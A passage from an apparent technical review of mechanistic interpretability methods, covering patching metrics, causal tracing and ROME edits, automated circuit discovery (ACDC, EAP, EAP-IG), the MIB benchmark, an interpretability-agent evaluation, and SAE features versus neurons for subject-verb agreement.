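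Negative head 11.10 went undetected because of the metric. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" leaves the original answer with an average probability of only 3%, so no patch can lower it by more than about 3 points. A harmful head had to lower it by 2.7 points to count as detected, and 11.10 lowered it by 2.2. Noise leaves the original answer at 13%, so a harmful head can lower it by more. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with three unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.05%. Probability then missed both negative heads, but the logit difference could still detect them.

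The heads Zhang and Nanda detected on the year-comparison task only partly support their low opinion of noise there. Using noise, they detected five of the circuit's seven heads with probability or KL divergence but only two with logit difference. Using replacement, they detected four with logit difference or KL divergence and three with probability. The only other heads they found to help using noise with probability, 6.1 and 7.11, are the ones Hanna and colleagues had added for number sequences. At least on this task, the effect of the corruption depends on the metric.

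### Does noise break the mechanism?

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise, like zero ablation, puts the model out of distribution by creating activations unlike any that real text produces. If so, the patching results partly reflect how later layers react to unusual input. They looked for signs of this problem in the indirect-object circuit.

Head 0.10 is a duplicate token head, so restoring its output should help, but under noise doing so made the right answer less likely. In the noised run, the head had largely stopped attending to the first "John". Zhang and Nanda think that noise affects early layers most, and this head reads the noised embedding directly. The lost attention is not surprising by itself, because a corruption is supposed to remove the signal that "John" repeats. It is stranger that restoring the right signal did harm, which never happened with replacement.

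They also examined the name movers' attention. In clean prompts, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". When a replacement made "John" the right answer, the pattern was the same with the names exchanged. Under noise, the heads put 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". This could mean the mechanism had broken down, but a working mechanism might also divide its attention if the noise hid which name was repeated.

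The best evidence comes from restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads, which normally direct the name movers. After a replacement, restoring them recovered the whole logit difference (a restored share of 1.04) and brought the name movers' attention nearly back to normal. After noise, restoring them recovered only 0.49, and the attention stayed abnormal. Missing information from these heads can't explain the difference, because it was restored in both cases. Some other effect of the noise probably still reached the name movers.

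Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. It comes from one task in GPT-2 small, with noise on one token, while the factual recall experiments used a larger model and noise on the whole subject. Out-of-distribution activations are a plausible cause of the higher noise peak in factual recall, but these tests don't confirm it.

Too little noise is also a risk. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, a model may still recover the right answer. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens with a suitable match whenever one exists, and using noise only when none does.

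### What each metric registers

Suppose a patch adds 2 to the logit of the right answer and leaves all other logits unchanged. This multiplies the odds of the right answer by *e*², about 7.4. If its probability was 27%, its odds rise from 0.27/0.73, or 0.37, to 2.73, a probability of 73%. If its probability was 0.1%, the same patch raises it to only 0.7%.

| Probability before | Probability after | Change in probability | Change in log-probability | Change in logit difference |
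|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.6 points | 1.99 | 2 |
| 27% | 73% | 46 points | 1.00 | 2 |
| 95% | 99.3% | 4.3 points | 0.04 | 2 |

The patch changes the logit difference by the same amount in every row. Its effect on probability is far larger in the middle of the range, so a plot of patching effects can have a sharp peak where the underlying contributions differ only modestly. Log-probability follows the logit closely while the answer is unlikely but hardly changes once the answer is nearly certain. Accuracy depends only on the top answer, so it could change in the 27% row but not in the other two.

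Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with GPT-2 medium and the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". As they patched successive layers, the rank of the right answer changed sharply near layer 15. Near layer 17, a modest rise in logit difference produced a large rise in probability, after which log-probability levelled off. Someone looking for the most important layer could pick a different one depending on the metric.

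The metrics also differ in what they exclude. A unit that makes every city more likely raises both the probability and the log-probability of "Paris" but leaves the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" unchanged. KL divergence covers the whole output, so it suits studies that aim to explain the full prediction. It registers harmful units as well as helpful ones, but it also registers changes unrelated to the choice between Paris and Rome, such as whether the next word is a city.

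As in the milk example, the logit difference can also rise when a patch merely damages the model. Suppose that on the corrupted prompt about the Colosseum, the model gives "Rome" a probability of 80% and "Paris" 0.2%, so the logit difference ("Paris" minus "Rome") is −6.0. A patch then disrupts the model so that "Rome" falls to 1%, "Paris" stays at 0.2%, and the rest goes to unrelated words. The logit difference rises to −1.6. If the clean run scored 6.0, the restored share is 0.37, although "Paris" is no more likely than before. The probability and log-probability of "Paris" would both show no effect. This is a particular risk in denoising, because the corrupted run usually starts with a confident wrong answer that any damage will weaken.

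The choice of metric also affects Meng and colleagues' conclusion about the last subject token. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at every position in GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time, and added up the effects over all layers. They then divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the tokens in the middle of the subject.

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
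|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With either corruption, the last token looks more important when measured by probability than by logit difference. With noise and logit difference, the middle tokens have the larger total effect. Replacement gives a higher ratio than noise on both metrics, so it better supports the claim about the last token, even though it weakens the peak in the middle layers.

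Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several metrics, since each extra one takes little compute once the model has run. If the metrics agree, the evidence is stronger. For example, Zhang and Nanda studied code completion in a four-layer model and detected the same two heads, 3.0 and 3.6, with every combination of corruption and metric. If the metrics disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most.

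### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues also tested their hypothesis by rewriting facts in the model's weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes the output matrix W of a single MLP layer. It treats this matrix as a memory that returns a value vector for each key vector. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, the researchers would:

1. Average the activations of the layer's neurons at the last token of "Space Needle" over several texts. This gives the key *k*.
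2. Search for an output *v* of the layer at that token that makes the model predict "Paris".
3. Change the matrix so that it returns *v* for *k*:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (*v* − W*k*) / ((C⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying W′ by *k* gives W*k* + (*v* − W*k*), which is *v*. The matrix C summarises the keys that the layer produces on Wikipedia text, and using it limits how much the edit disturbs other stored facts.

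The researchers edited layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, one fact at a time, in 7,500 tests. After editing, the false answer was more likely than the true one in 100% of the tests and on 96.4% of reworded prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, which the edit should leave alone, the true answer was still more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. When they tried other layers and tokens, edits generalised best in the middle layers at the last subject token, where causal tracing had also found the largest effects. They took this as confirmation that these layers store the facts.

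That match is between averages over many facts, whereas Hase and colleagues looked at individual facts. If causal tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit to a layer should work better for facts with a large tracing effect at that layer. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, edited each one at several layers with ROME, and measured how far the edit moved the probability of the false answer towards 1.

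The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effects raised this to only 94.8%.

This could partly be a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for the tracing effects to explain. Success on reworded prompts varied more, but tracing effects added little there too, raising the explained variance from 27.9% to 30.3%. They got similar results with GPT-2 XL, with wider windows, and with zero ablation instead of noise. Selecting the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers did not help either.

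They then changed the aim of the edit. When the aim was to erase a fact rather than replace it, the tracing effects added at most 0.3 percentage points to the explained variance, although a fact's location might be expected to matter more for erasure. The largest gain, 3.2 points, came from training the model to give the right answer when the subject was noised, a task that most closely resembles causal tracing and has little practical use. Even there, the choice of layer mattered far more than the tracing effects.

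Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, because the residual stream accumulates information from all of them. On this view, many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so. This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture about the middle layers. Both papers cite the same study of BERT, an earlier language model, but Meng and colleagues cite it as evidence that changing the order of layers makes little difference, while Hase and colleagues cite it as evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage.

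A successful edit at a layer is therefore weak evidence that the model stored the original fact there. This weakens ROME as a test of the storage hypothesis but doesn't refute the hypothesis. Hase and colleagues still think that causal tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact. They also credit it with drawing attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Their tests cover short English prompts about simple facts, two models of up to 6 billion parameters, and edits to MLP layers only.

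Researchers still use causal tracing to choose where to edit. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats the tracing on Gemma-2-2B and selects layers 3 to 10, where the effects of freezing the MLP outputs and freezing the attention outputs differ most. It edits with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads a change over several layers. It also compares eight ranges of layers by making the same 1,000 edits in each. Given Hase and colleagues' results, a direct comparison like this is a better guide to where edits work than the tracing effects are.

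## Automating the search on circuits already known

Researchers traced the circuits for predicting indirect objects and years by hand, patching backwards from the output. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, so a person can test only a fraction of them. Conmy and colleagues wrote an algorithm, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), that automates this patching. They tested it on behaviours with known circuits to compare its results with the earlier ones.

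### How ACDC removes edges

The researcher supplies a graph of the model, a set of clean prompts with corrupted partners, and a threshold τ. ACDC then works as follows:

1. Take the whole graph as the current circuit, and order its units from the output back to the input.
2. At the next unit in that order, pick one of the incoming edges and cut it provisionally. Along this edge, the unit now receives the sender's activation from the corrupted prompt.
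3. Run the model and compute the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's, averaged over the prompts.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, put it back.
5. Do the same for the unit's other incoming edges, then move to the next unit.

With G for the full model and H for the current circuit, the condition for removing an edge is

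D(G, H without the edge) − D(G, H) < τ

Suppose τ is 0.05 and the current divergence is 0.10. Cutting one edge raises the divergence to 0.12, so ACDC leaves that edge out and starts the next test from 0.12. Cutting another raises it to 0.20, so ACDC restores that edge. The threshold limits how much each cut can add to the divergence, but not the total. Twenty cuts that each add 0.04 would all pass, and together they would add 0.8.

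ACDC leaves earlier cuts in place during later tests, so the order of the tests can matter. Conmy and colleagues built a toy model in which two heads feed an OR gate, and ACDC kept only the head it tested second. The order in which ACDC visited the heads within a layer also affected the results in one of their language tasks.

The researcher still has to choose the behaviour, both sets of prompts, the units, the metric, the threshold and the order. ACDC is also slow because each edge needs its own run of the model. A search for the indirect-object circuit with whole heads as units took 8 minutes on an A100 GPU, but some larger searches took several hours.

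### Tests against circuits found by hand

On the year-comparison task, one run of ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which belong to the circuit that researchers had found by hand. They cover all five of the circuit's component types. The version of the circuit used for this test has 262 edges, so the run recovered about a quarter of them. Conmy and colleagues had to decide which edges the published description implied. They generally joined every member of one group to every member of the next, which made it easier for an edge to count as correct.

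On the indirect-object task, one run of the automated search, using KL divergence as the metric, kept nine heads. All nine belong to the published circuit of 26, but neither negative name mover was among them. A much lower threshold recovered both, but the run kept 443 edges, some involving heads outside the published circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11. When the metric was the logit difference, no threshold recovered the negative heads. Cutting a harmful edge raises the logit difference, so a search designed to keep this metric high will always accept the cut.

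To compare methods without relying on one threshold, the researchers ran each at many settings. For each method, they plotted the share of reference edges recovered against the share of other edges wrongly included, and took the area under the curve. A perfect method scores 1, and ranking the edges at random would give about 0.5. They joined the points pessimistically, so a score below 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean a method is worse than guessing.

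| Task | Corrupted activations, KL divergence | Corrupted activations, task metric | Zeros, KL divergence | Zeros, task metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 | 0.929 |
| Year comparison | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 | 0.491 |
| Indirect objects | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 | 0.447 |
| Compiled model: proportions | Not applicable | 0.679 | Not applicable | 1.000 |
| Compiled model: reversal | Not applicable | 0.200 | Not applicable | 1.000 |

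The run that found the 68 edges used the task's own metric, probability difference, which scores only 0.461 across all thresholds. A good threshold existed, but someone without the published circuit would have had no obvious way to choose it.

The compiled models come from Tracr, a program that translates a short algorithm into transformer weights, so researchers know the right circuit in advance. One model computes the proportion of items so far in a list that are "x", and the other reverses a list. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold above 0 when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it used activations from other (corrupted) inputs. One possible reason is that two lists can share elements, so swapping an activation between them may change nothing. The researchers had already randomised the position information in the corrupted inputs, because otherwise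 ACDC missed every component that depends only on position.

Replacing activations with zeros worked worse on all three language tasks when the metric was KL divergence, especially on the indirect-object task. So although compiled models provide an exact answer to check against, the settings that work best on them don't carry over to trained models.

### The docstring task and the choice of metric

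The docstring task uses a four-layer, attention-only model trained on English and Python code. Heimersheim and Janiak had traced how this model completes a function's documentation. For example, if the function's definition lists the arguments *files, obj, state, size, shape, option* and the documentation has already described *state* and *size*, the next name should be *shape*. In the corrupted prompts, the argument names are random.

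ACDC found a 34-edge circuit that closely matches the 37-edge circuit found by hand. Both contain heads 0.5, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6. ACDC also included head 1.0, which Heimersheim and Janiak had added to their circuit to improve its performance without knowing where it connected. It missed head 1.2, a supporting head that appeared in larger circuits.

However, neither circuit performs the task. The full model has a mean logit difference of 0.48, compared with −1.6 for the hand-made circuit and −1.7 for ACDC's, so both circuits give a wrong name the higher logit on average. A larger ACDC circuit of 258 edges reaches 0.58. A recovery score of 0.982 shows that ACDC's edges match those the earlier researchers found, but it doesn't show that those edges are enough to produce the behaviour.

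Conmy and colleagues write that using the task's own metric helped on the docstring task and hurt on the indirect-object and years tasks. Their scores clearly show the harm on indirect objects, where replacing KL divergence with the logit difference lowers the score from 0.869 to 0.589. The benefit on docstrings is much less clear. The logit difference raises that score only when the search replaces activations with zeros, and otherwise lowers it slightly, from 0.982 to 0.972. One search with the logit difference found a circuit that favours the right name by 0.32, but that circuit has 98 edges, nearly three times as many as the 34-edge circuit.

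The researchers prefer KL divergence partly because a search can over-optimise a task metric. On the indirect-object task, some circuits reached a logit difference above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model. Requiring the circuit to match the full model's logit difference made the search unstable, with values between 1.5 and 5.0 in a single run.

The same tests included subnetwork probing, which gives each unit a mask between 0 and 1 that blends its clean and corrupted activations. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to keep the predictions close to the full model's while switching off as many units as possible. The method then rounds each mask to 0 or 1. With KL divergence and corrupted activations, it scored below ACDC on all three language tasks, such as 0.823 against 0.869 on indirect objects. But it was less sensitive than ACDC to the metric, scoring 0.806 with KL divergence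 and 0.812 with the probability difference on the year task. It also scored somewhat higher than it should have on networks with shuffled weights, which no longer perform the task and so have no circuit to find.

No method has performed best on every task. *IBCircuit* (2026), which also learns its masks, recovers the indirect-object circuit better than ACDC and the other methods it is compared with, but does worse than ACDC on the year task. The paper suggests that the year task may be harder to learn because it has many correct answers.

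ACDC has also helped with a behaviour that had no known circuit. Mathwin and colleagues used it to study why GPT-2 small continues "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with the right pronoun. They found from the circuit that important information passes through the word "is", then checked this with attention patterns and path patching.

### Estimating every patch at once

The number of runs ACDC needs grows with the number of edges, and each run takes longer in a larger model. Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids most of this computation by using gradients to estimate the effect of every patch.

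Take an edge from unit u to unit v, and write *z* for u's clean activation and *z*′ for its corrupted one. Patching the edge changes v's input by *z*′ − *z*. If the change is small, the metric m responds almost linearly:

m(patched) − m(clean) ≈ (*z*′ − *z*) · ∇m

Here ∇m is the gradient of the metric with respect to v's input, which measures how fast the metric changes as that input changes. One backward pass gives the gradient at every unit, so EAP can score all the edges with a clean run, a corrupted run and one backward pass. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) builds a circuit from the *k* edges with the largest absolute scores.

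The estimate uses only the slope at the clean activation, so it can be misleading if the metric is flat there. Suppose *m* = min(*z*, 1), with a clean *z* of 3 and a corrupted *z* of 0. Patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0, a change of −1. But the gradient at *z* = 3 is 0, so the estimate is (0 − 3) × 0 = 0, and EAP would rank this edge among the least important.

KL divergence causes the same problem for every edge. The divergence between the clean model and itself is 0, the lowest possible value, so the gradient there is 0 too. EAP therefore can't use the metric that worked best for ACDC.

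Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, fixed this with integrated gradients, an older technique for measuring how much each part of an input matters. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input:

score = (*z*′ − *z*) · (1/n) Σ ∇m at *x*′ + (k/n)(*x* − *x*′), for k = 1 to n

Here *x* and *x*′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. In the example, the gradient is 1 when *z* is below 1 and 0 when it is above 1. One third of the path from 0 to 3 lies below 1, so the average gradient over the path is 1/3, and (0 − 3) × 1/3 gives the correct change of −1.

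| Method | Average gradient | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0 | 0 |
| EAP-IG, 5 steps | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| EAP-IG, 100 steps | 0.33 | −0.99 |
| Actual patch | Not needed | −1 |

Five steps, the number the researchers chose, are enough to detect the edge, though they underestimate its effect. In this example, *z* moves in a straight line between its two values. In a transformer, EAP-IG blends the embeddings and lets the model recompute everything else, so activations inside the model can follow a curved path. The scores for internal edges therefore remain estimates even with many steps. A variant by Marks and colleagues blends the activations layer by layer instead, which takes longer.

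### Faithfulness instead of agreement

Earlier tests of EAP measured how much its circuits overlapped with hand-made ones. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov instead measured faithfulness on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They wanted circuits that kept at least 85% of the model's performance with only 1–2% of its edges.

EAP-IG matched or beat EAP when both used the task's metric. On the year task it was ahead by about 0.1 for small circuits, and on naming a capital's country it was ahead by at least 0.2. EAP did worst on subject-verb agreement, where its circuits were useless until they had 1,000 edges. They lacked the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, which all the other methods ranked highly.

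On the indirect-object task, circuits built from actual patches quickly passed 0.8 faithfulness, while EAP and EAP-IG with the logit difference levelled off at 0.6. But when the task was to name a word's category, such as "gems" for diamonds, only EAP-IG with KL divergence reached full faithfulness. The researchers warn that it may have done so by leaving out heads that lower the score.

Overlap was a poor substitute for this test. The circuits for word categories and for capitals share many units, with an overlap of 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.20 on the category task. A few crucial edges can matter more than how many edges two circuits share.

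EAP-IG can also trade precision for speed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares it with ACDC on a copying task in models of several sizes. When the two methods' circuits had the same number of edges, EAP-IG's circuits kept only 2–15% of the accuracy of the four larger models, while ACDC's kept 79–99%. EAP-IG's circuits needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC's to do comparably well.

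### A shared benchmark

Since each study had its own tasks and scoring, Mueller and colleagues built the MIB benchmark to compare methods on the same terms. Its tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Every prompt comes with a fixed corrupted version. Part of the test data is private, and the indirect object prompts in that part use names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

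The benchmark scores a whole series of circuits from each method, with sizes *k* from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. With f(*k*) as the faithfulness at each size, it computes

CPR = ∫ f(*k*) d*k*

CMD = ∫ | 1 − f(*k*) | d*k*

CPR (circuit performance ratio) measures how well circuits do the task, so higher is better. CMD (circuit-model distance) measures how far the circuits are from matching the model, so the ideal is 0. The table gives CMD for some of the methods.

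| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 | Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 | Easy science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Actual edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | Not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
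| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | Not run |
| Attribution patching of whole units | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average on both measures. Choosing whole units did badly because it includes all of each unit's outgoing edges. The comparison doesn't include ACDC.

Actual edge patching had mixed results although it measures each effect exactly. Mueller and colleagues could run it on only a few examples, which may be part of the reason. It also tests each edge in an otherwise intact model, so it can mispredict the effect of removing thousands of edges at once. However, the learned mask, which is optimised over many edges together, did not rank first either.

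CMD gives small circuits very little weight. If a method's circuits failed completely at every size up to 2% of the edges and were perfect from 5% upwards, the method would still score about 0.035, almost the same as EAP-IG on GPT-2 small. Yet circuits with 1–2% of the edges are the ones researchers hope to interpret. Someone looking for a small circuit should therefore check faithfulness at that size rather than rely on the overall score.

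Three teams entered eight methods in a competition on the benchmark later in 2025. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that the best CPR came from averaging the edge scores of four methods, including EAP and both versions of EAP-IG. This averaging raised CPR on indirect objects in GPT-2 small from 1.85 for EAP-IG to 2.43.

Another team noticed that an edge can help on some prompts and hurt on others, so they resampled the prompts many times and kept only edges whose scores had a consistent sign. Combining this filter with a better way of selecting edges gave some of the best CMD scores, such as 0.01 on indirect objects in Qwen-2.5. But on colour questions in Llama-3.1 the combination scored 0.45, worse than EAP-IG's 0.14.

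A CPR of 2.43 means the circuits scored more than twice as high as the full model on average. Their CMD must then be at least 1.43, which is poor. Methods that do well on both measures must therefore use different circuits for each, probably leaving out harmful edges for CPR and keeping them for CMD. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) examines a recent method, Matryoshka Attribution, and attributes most of its lead in CPR to scores above the full model's. The same method was the worst in that comparison at matching the full model.

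Faithfulness may also fail to pick the better of two circuits of equal size. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reran several search methods with 30 random seeds for each task. In some cases, a method had already found a better circuit that choosing by faithfulness would have rejected.

*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports that its search method achieves CPR and CMD scores comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG. *MechRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a single policy for removing edges in GPT-2 small. The policy found faithful circuits for all twelve behaviours it was trained on and for one it had not seen.

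### What CircuitKIT standardises

Most of these methods come with their own code and file formats, which makes them hard to compare on a new task. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library that provides thirteen search methods through one interface. The developers have tested six of them, including ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG, on four families of models, and the other seven only on the indirect-object task in GPT-2.

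Each search produces the same kind of record, which lists the model, the task, the method and its settings, and a score for each component. Six diagnostics can use this record to evaluate the circuit, and other tools can use it to prune or edit the model. Seth and colleagues chose several diagnostics because the type of ablation can change how search methods rank.

Most search methods need matched pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, but a researcher's own data often has only the clean ones. CircuitKIT can also generate the corrupted prompts from a template, check that they line up with the clean ones, or use one of two methods that work without pairs. This saves labour, but the researcher still has to decide what the corruption should change.

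### Agents that interpret the units

ACDC and its successors do not explain what the units in a circuit do. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* gave this job to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1, a language model from Anthropic. The agent received the units of six published circuits, including those for indirect objects and years, and 20 prompts for each task.

The agent studied one unit at a time. It could look at attention patterns, apply the logit lens, patch activations and write its own prompts. In each round it proposed three to five hypotheses and chose experiments to test them, averaging 14 tool calls per unit. For the indirect-object circuit, for example, it replaced giving with talking in the prompts to see whether a head responded only to gifts. Claude then grouped the units by function, and another model, GPT-5, judged which published description each explanation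 matched.

The agent's explanations often, but not consistently, agreed with the published ones. A simpler system did about as well. It gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one go, without further tests. The scoring covered only the final explanations, so the agent got no credit for testing its ideas on new prompts.

Some disagreements could come from errors in the published descriptions. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. On 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

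Agreement can be misleading too, because Claude may have been trained on the published papers. When asked about the indirect-object circuit without any experimental results, it correctly listed the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads and the four induction heads. It also named all three duplicate token heads, but wrongly added two others to that group. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

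The agent's ordinary output did not make this obvious. It never mentioned recognising the task and mostly avoided the paper's terms, although the simpler system once called head 9.9 a "name mover". The systems also did not reproduce the published findings perfectly. On a different task, tracking which object is in which box, Claude could guess an algorithm close to the published one even though it showed no sign of knowing the paper.

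To find out how much the systems relied on memory, the researchers mixed the experimental results for the indirect-object circuit with randomly shuffled ones. If Claude had only been reciting the paper, the noise should have made little difference. Accuracy hardly changed until shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then dropped sharply, which shows that the systems used the evidence. The steady accuracy up to 70% is harder to interpret, because Claude could have been drawing on memory or could still have detected the pattern despite the noise.

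The researchers also tried a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely affect the model's predictions. They swapped the weights for each pair of heads in a circuit, first those that determine where a head attends and then those that determine what it moves. They used the change in predictions to score, from −1 to 1, how well each grouping put similar heads together.

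On the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, the published groups scored 0.21, random groups −0.28 and the agent's 0.03 on average. In four of the five circuits tested, groupings that scored higher tended to agree more with the published one. The exception was the indirect-object circuit in Pythia-160M, which has the doubtful previous token head. An agent can't pass the swap test by recalling a paper's wording, but the test measures only how the heads are grouped, so it could group them well and still describe their function wrongly.

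## Subject-verb agreement: heads, neurons or learned features as units

ACDC, EAP and the interpretability agent mostly worked with whole attention heads and MLP layers, which can each carry several kinds of information. The S-inhibition heads, for example, pass on both a name and a position, so patching one of them swaps both signals at once. Wang and colleagues separated the signals by changing the prompts. Using smaller units, such as single neurons or learned features, is another way to separate them.

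Researchers have compared neurons and features on subject-verb agreement. After "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are", because the subject, "keys", is plural, even though the nearest noun is singular. The corrupted prompt is "The key to the cabinet", which calls for "is". "Cabinet" is singular in both prompts, so patching traces only the subject's number. Marks and colleagues used four kinds of prompt.

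| Structure | Clean prompt | Right verb | Corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | The parent |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars |

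### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that tries to undo this. It rewrites an activation *x* as

*x* = Σ *fᵢvᵢ* + *b* + *ε*

Each feature is a fixed direction *vᵢ*, and *fᵢ* is how active that feature is on the current token. The vector *b* is constant, and *ε* is the error, or what the features don't reconstruct. Training penalises both the error and the total feature activation, so only a few features are active at a time. If one feature stands for plural nouns and another for household objects, a researcher can patch the first at "keys" without changing the second.

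Marks and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each layer of Pythia-70M. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activation had dimensions. Every feature at every token position was a unit, as was every error vector. The metric was the logit difference between the two verb forms.

They estimated each unit's effect with integrated gradients in ten steps, because a single gradient underestimated the effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. They then averaged the effects over the prompts and kept the units above a threshold.

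### How many units the behaviour needs

To score a circuit, the researchers mean-ablated everything outside it, with a separate average for each token position. They started the ablation at layer 2 because the earliest layers handle specific words and the test prompts contained different words.

Fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Removing a few features was enough to eliminate the behaviour, but the same effect required removing hundreds of neurons. Human raters also found the features significantly easier to interpret than neurons.

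The count of 100 understates the size of the feature circuits, because it includes error vectors, each of which counts as one unit but has as many dimensions as the activation it comes from. The errors make up only 1–15% of the variance in the activations, but without the residual stream errors the circuits performed far worse, and adding more features could not make up the loss. Leaving out the attention and MLP errors did less damage. But removing a few features eliminated the behaviour even when all the errors stayed in place, so the errors can't produce it alone.

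A circuit small enough to label by hand accounts for still less of the model's behaviour. For agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 units remained, with a faithfulness of 0.21. These units form two routes. In one, features detect the number of the subject and promote matching verb forms. In the other, features that detect the start of a phrase or clause help carry the number to the end of that phrase or clause, just before the verb. This circuit overlaps considerably with the one for prepositional phrases, so the model seems to treat the two structures much alike. It overlaps less with the circuits for the other two structures.

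The labels were also useful outside this task. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then picked the features that seemed irrelevant to profession, and the researchers ablated them. On balanced data, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%. This selection would probably not have worked if the labels had been badly wrong.

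### Which neurons to count

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, from the research lab Transluce, challenges the comparison with neurons. An MLP layer expands its input into a large set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, and then mixes them into the layer's output with a second matrix. The nonlinear function encourages single concepts to line up with single neurons before the mixing, and the paper calls these neurons MLP activations. Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any single coordinate of an activation, including coordinates of the mixed output and of the residual stream, where nothing in the architecture encourages such alignment.

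The Transluce researchers ran the same four kinds of prompt on Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 pairs to find each circuit and 40 to test it. With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. RelP, a different attribution method, closed the remaining gap, with about 200 neurons giving nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

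RelP takes the gradient through a simplified version of the model that fixes the attention weights, the scaling in each normalisation step and the multiplier that the nonlinear function applies to each neuron at their values on the current prompt. The only remaining nonlinearity is that each Llama neuron multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose these are *x* and 3*x*. At *x* = 2 their product is 12, but the gradient (6*x* = 12) times the input is 24, which gives the input twice the credit it should get. RelP halves the gradient at each such product so that the credit adds up correctly. It needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in this study.

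The two papers' numbers are not like for like.

| | Marks and colleagues | *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and metric | Four agreement structures, logit difference | The same |
| Model | Pythia-70M | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Neurons | Coordinates of attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream | MLP activations |
| SAE features per dimension | 64 | 8 |
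| Attribution | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients and RelP |
| Neurons needed | About 1,500 for half the performance | About 200 for nearly all of it |

The tests also remove different amounts of the model. Testing a circuit of MLP activations ablates only the MLP neurons outside the circuit, while Marks and colleagues also ablated units in the attention outputs and the residual stream. The 200 neurons were therefore tested with every attention layer still running, so the drop from 1,500 to 200 can't be attributed to better neurons alone.

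The comparison within the Transluce study is fairer because the features and neurons come from the same model and are tested on the same prompts. MLP activations and features of the MLP outputs do about equally well. The study also found a similar pattern in two Gemma-2 models. On this task, then, circuit size isn't a reason to prefer features over neurons.

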